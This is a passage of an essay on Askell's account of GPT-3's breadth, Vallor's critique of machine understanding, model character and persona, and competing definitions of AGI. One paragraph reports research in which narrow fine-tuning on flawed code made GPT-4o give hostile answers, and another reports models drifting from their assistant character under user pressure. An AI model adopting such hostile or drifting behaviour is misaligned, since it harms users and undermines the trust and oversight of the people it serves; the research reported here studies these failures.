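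Vallor's view partly provides what Askell asked for, because it rules out a whole class of systems and gives a reason. It also means that no benchmark could show that GPT-3 understands, since a benchmark records separate performances. If Vallor is right, Askell's programme of predicting what models can and can't do would not help answer whether they understand.

However, Vallor also calls understanding a functional component of intelligence, without which intelligence fails in just the ways that GPT-3 failed. If so, systems that lack understanding should keep failing in those ways, but leading models no longer typically write essays that keep reversing their position. A long mathematical proof also has to hold together from beginning to end. Vallor could reply that a model can produce a coherent text without taking part in a shared world, but then the incoherent essay was poor evidence that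 GPT-3 lacked understanding. Her argument is stronger as a claim about what understanding is than as a forecast of what machines without it will be unable to do.

Vallor's argument also applies most directly to a model that retains nothing between conversations. She allows that something other than an animal could in principle do the work of understanding. Buckner's comment proposes giving a model like GPT-3 a memory of past interactions and a separate component for choosing between courses of action. Such a system would have a history, but a record of conversations may fall well short of the social labour Vallor means.

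Askell's narrower questions, about reference to the world and data other than text, also came up elsewhere in the symposium. Another reader pointed to a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argue that a system trained only on text can't fully understand language. Chalmers shared the worry that GPT-3 never connects its words to perception and action. He expected such systems to break the concept of understanding into several parts. If so, there may be no single precise account of understanding, and a model could understand a task in the sense Askell seems to rely on, by identifying it correctly, without meeting Vallor's standard.

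### Sarah, Bob and the assistant

Askell notes that GPT-3 also differed from a person with many talents by taking its identity from the prompt. If a prompt began "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", the model would call itself Sarah and speak well of science. If the prompt instead introduced Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, the model would call itself Bob and criticise science. Askell's explanation is that many different people wrote the training text, so a model that predicts text well should continue each prompt as the person who began it.

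GPT-3 had many skills but no single person who possessed them, which complicates reading Askell's title as an allusion to the Renaissance polymath. Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon and suggested that questions about agency might be better asked about the characters it produces than about the model itself. Asking what GPT-3 believed about science also makes little sense, since the answer depends on who the prompt says is speaking.

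Developers have since used further training to give their models a default character, usually that of a helpful assistant. This became Askell's job at Anthropic, which introduced what it calls character training with Claude 3 in 2024. The model generates several answers to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a list of desired traits, and the rankings are then used as training data. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's values and personality should stay the same across contexts, though it may change its tone or play a part, as an actor does. It could still speak as Sarah or Bob if a user asked, but it should do so as Claude playing a role.

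Research suggests that this kind of stability is real but limited, because a narrow change in training can alter much of a model's apparent character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original gave none.

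Conversation alone can also shift a model's character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of several open models playing a wide range of characters, and found a direction in it that tracks how close a model is to its usual assistant character. Models tended to drift away from that character when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Holding the activity within its normal range reduced the drift. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties these models only loosely to the assistant character, so they keep more of GPT-3's changeability than their ordinary behaviour suggests.

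## From "renaissance models" to "sparks of AGI" and later definitions

Askell's essay describes what GPT-3 could do without claiming that it had general intelligence. Other writers have attributed general intelligence to GPT-3 or its successors based on much the same kind of evidence. Their claims differ from hers in what they attribute to the model, what evidence they offer, what standard they apply, and whether they describe an existing system or where such systems are heading.

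### Chalmers and the "mindless path"

In the same symposium, Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence". Like Askell, he points to its abilities in many domains and its capacity to pick up tasks from a few examples. He adds that it could play chess and Go, though not especially well, and write computer programs from informal instructions. He compares it mainly with earlier AI, which did well only in specialised fields such as game-playing. He thinks GPT-3 had at least a weak form of intelligence, if intelligence is measured by behaviour.

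His more ambitious idea is that GPT-3 suggests a "mindless path" to AGI. Training only fits the model to the statistics of language. But predicting text very well requires some of the capacities that make up general intelligence, so an unintelligent process might still produce them. For instance, a system that can add is best able to predict the answer that follows a sum.

The argument depends on how good the prediction has to be. GPT-3 predicted text well but still got most five-digit sums wrong, so a model can evidently predict a great deal of text without being able to add. Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 itself mattered less than where it was heading, and he expected a period of disappointment. He also thought that language models might need other mechanisms for perception and action, and that human-level AGI was probably still decades away.

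Askell reports the tasks GPT-3 can do and asks what they mean. Unlike Chalmers, she does not infer a property of the model from them, so a reader who rejects his inference can still accept everything she says about GPT-3's performance.

### GPT-4 and the "sparks" paper

In March 2023, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on an early version of GPT-4. According to Baum and Villasenor's *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (2023), it concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be regarded as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The team defined AGI as a system with broad abilities at or above human level, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) reports that the researchers also called GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI". That is a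 weaker claim, because a step towards AGI need not be an early version of it.

In Microsoft Research's interview *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said the team didn't rely on benchmarks because they were too easy for GPT-4 and their questions might have been in its training data. Google had hidden a code in its benchmark BIG-bench so that developers could detect such leaks, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. The team therefore made up its own tasks. In the best known, Bubeck asked GPT-4 for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, because he was fairly sure nobody had published one.

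According to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald, the researchers later deleted the code for the unicorn's horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program to draw a unicorn again, which it did. This result is harder to explain as copying than the original drawing, but it is only one case.

GPT-4 failed other tests. In Bubeck's example, the model is given a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and is allowed to change one digit to reach a different result. A person would try several digits, but GPT-4 guessed one and then tried to justify the mistake. Bubeck concluded that it couldn't plan ahead. Planning is part of his team's own definition of AGI, so "incomplete" here means that a large part is missing.

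The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claim silly because it was "entirely open to interpretation", and asked whether a calculator might also be an early, incomplete AGI. His objection is sound for systems with some breadth, because "early and incomplete" sets no lower limit and it is hard to say what result would refute the claim. A calculator is easy to exclude because it has no breadth. Marcus also objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so outsiders couldn't tell which tasks were new to the model. They couldn't repeat the experiments either, because Microsoft had tested a version that was never publicly available.

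Bubeck and his colleague Peter Lee told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour. They settled on "sparks" for the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. That reason doesn't make the paper's claim any easier to test.

In his interview, Bubeck suggested a clearer test, which was to prove theorems that people can't prove, such as the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-4 couldn't do this, but later models have proved results that were still open. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, mentions correct proofs for isolated problems, including some posed by Paul Erdős. Such proofs are evidence of mathematical ability, but they don't show how many other things a system can do.

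Marcus's criticisms apply only partly to Askell. Her phrase "pretty well" is also vague, but Brown and colleagues had published the scores it was based on, described the training data and searched that data for test questions, so readers could check much of what she said.

### Grading performance and generality separately

In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an explicit scale, which should make such claims easier to test. It grades performance (how a system compares with people on a task) separately from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level). They judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They don't require physical tasks, but they treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality.

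| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | Not graded | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
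| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system is placed at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 1 because it was weaker at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. They leave open which tasks should count, but expect that a system would need to pass a very high share of them, though probably not all.

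Morris and colleagues don't rate GPT-3, but under their scheme it probably belongs in the general column, because it did a wide range of language tasks and could pick up some new ones from a prompt. It is doubtful that picking up a task this way counts as learning a skill, since GPT-3 retained nothing beyond the prompt.

GPT-3's performance is harder to place. On SAT analogies it beat the average college applicant, which suggests Level 2 for that task. But it judged word senses no better than chance and got most five-digit sums wrong, and an unskilled adult would probably have done better at both. If GPT-3 was far from human level on most tasks, as Askell says, it seems to fall short even of Level 1. Level 0 doesn't fit either, because it is for systems without AI. The scheme has no cell for a machine that does many tasks worse than an unskilled person, which roughly describes GPT-3. A lenient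 grader would put it with ChatGPT under "Emerging AGI", a label that Askell's essay avoids.

The scheme also has only two grades of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which proposes five levels of generality instead. Finer grades would suit Askell's argument better, because she is interested in how breadth grows with scale, and a model can become much broader while staying in the general column.

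### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It fixes a list of ten abilities in advance, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

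| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

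GPT-4, in which the Microsoft team saw sparks of AGI, scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on learned patterns, and it includes finding the rule behind a set of examples. Askell thought GPT-3 had found such a rule in Roish, her invented language. Either GPT-3's success with Roish depended on familiar patterns, or Hendrycks and colleagues require much more than one small success.

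GPT-3 would have lost at least 30 points because it couldn't process images or sound and couldn't store anything it learned from a prompt. It would presumably have scored below GPT-4's 27.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system can earn nine points for speed while having no lasting memory, and he doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. This objection matters more for interpreting a score like 57 than for the definition, since a system that scores zero in any area can't reach 100. But people will mostly quote intermediate scores, which depend heavily on the weights.

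The scores also go out of date quickly, and developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Levels of AGI, argues that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition or compare models with people rigorously enough, and proposes another list of cognitive abilities.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In 2023, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI already existed. They said that models such as ChatGPT and Claude were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input they could handle, the languages they used, and their ability to follow new instructions. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though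 it was far weaker than its successors.

Their argument, like Askell's, gives special importance to in-context learning. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers planned for, but in-context learning lets a model take on any task a user can describe, including ones its designers never thought of. By that standard, GPT-3 already had the main ingredient of AGI. In a newsletter quoted in hpc.social's *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!*, the writer Robin Sloan explicitly dates AGI to GPT-3. He argues that "general" is the key word in the term, and that earlier systems did only what their makers had trained them to do.

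Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied that this lowered the standard for AGI. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), they argue that AGI requires reliability as well as range, and that the models of the time couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. They add that a technology can turn out to have many uses without being intelligent. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, for example, and researchers now train AI on them. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that AGI requires performance as well as generality.

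These replies are convincing about the models of 2023, though the particular failures are weak evidence about current ones. The replies hardly affect Askell's claim, because she separates the number of tasks from the quality of the results and concedes that the quality was often poor.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues make a stronger claim. They consider a system generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, with depth as well as breadth. They don't require it to have a mind that works like a human one, or to be perfect or master every field, since no individual person does that either.

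Erika Johnson's account for the University of California sets out their three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier covers gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, since very few people reach it. For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

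Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from such results by arguing that we should judge machines as we judge each other. In the article, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.

| Claim | What it attributes | Main evidence | Standard | Present or direction |
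| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Askell on GPT-3 | Doing many tasks fairly well | Benchmarks and a few prompts | Fine-tuned models and people | Present, with a direction in the title |
| Chalmers on GPT-3 | Hints of general intelligence | Abilities in many domains | Earlier, specialised AI | Mainly direction |
| Microsoft team on GPT-4 | An early, incomplete AGI | Tasks the team made up | Human-level reasoning, planning and learning | Both |
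| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig on models of 2023 | The most important parts of AGI | Breadth and in-context learning | Competence at tasks nobody planned for | Present |
| Chen and colleagues on later models | Human-level general intelligence | Conversation, olympiads, expert problems | What we ask of individual people | Present |

Much of the disagreement is about the standard for AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use nearly the same evidence as Askell but reach a far stronger conclusion, because they count breadth as most of what AGI means. Chen and colleagues have better evidence, from better models, so they can require depth too.

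### Benchmarks and shifting definitions

Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that Chen and colleagues mistake test results for general intelligence. They note that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and that developers increasingly train models on questions like those in the tests. They also cite work on medical models that stayed accurate even when key information was missing from the question, which suggests the models were using shortcuts.

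This objection applies to Askell too, since her strongest evidence also comes from benchmarks. It is weaker against GPT-3 than against later models, because OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 for those tests. But a good score on TriviaQA still shows only that the model could answer that kind of question under test conditions, and is little evidence of how dependable it would be in ordinary use.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that automation by AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on how fast firms adopt the technology. Morris and colleagues explicitly leave adoption out of their definition because legal or social obstacles can hold back a capable system.

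The charge of redefinition is that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues replace this with broad success on tests. The term's history is more complicated. Morris and colleagues found its first use in a 1997 article on military technology, and they discuss nine different definitions or related proposals. The charge is more convincing where Chen and colleagues shift their own position. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that they begin with almost all human cognitive tasks but later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans, although some of those tasks involve controlling one. They could avoid this problem by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". None of these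 criticisms applies to Askell, because she never claims that GPT-3 meets a definition of AGI.

Their remaining argument is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In one study, language models often agreed with people about the reliability of news sources, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgement for lack of evidence. The difference is real, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour, so it supports more thorough tests and doesn't show that behaviour can never settle the matter.

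### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the more basic objection in the Daily Nous discussion. A machine could pass any typed test by looking up replies in a table that lists a suitable one for everything anyone could type, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that intelligence can't consist in producing the right answers.

No one could build such a table. GPT-3 accepts prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, and each token can be any of 50,000, so a table with an entry for every prompt of that length would need about 10<sup>9,600</sup> entries. Maudlin replies that size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that a system could in principle give good answers without being intelligent. He is right about that, but he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This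 assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A model with 175 billion parameters can't store a reply to every prompt, so it has to exploit regularities in language, which the table doesn't do.

Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know they are people, with brains like ours. Someone who knows that a shop is full of convincing artificial fruit should not trust a quick look at the fruit. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce human-like text should change what we infer from its text. This is a good reason to require more evidence from a machine than from a person, though it doesn't establish how much more.

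*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) goes further and argues that predicting tokens, the known mechanism, already explains what language models do, so there is no need to invoke intelligence as well. That seems too strong, because knowing how engineers trained a model doesn't explain how it reaches a particular answer. The argument would also have the odd consequence that people's behaviour would stop being evidence of intelligence once neuroscience had fully explained it.

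Neither Maudlin's objection nor Vannacci's affects Askell's claim that GPT-3 did many tasks fairly well, since even a look-up table can do tasks. But Maudlin's table is relevant to the question Askell left open about Roish, because the table would answer without generalising at all. A tester couldn't discover this from its answers alone, and would need to know something about how the system worked, or at least how much it could store.
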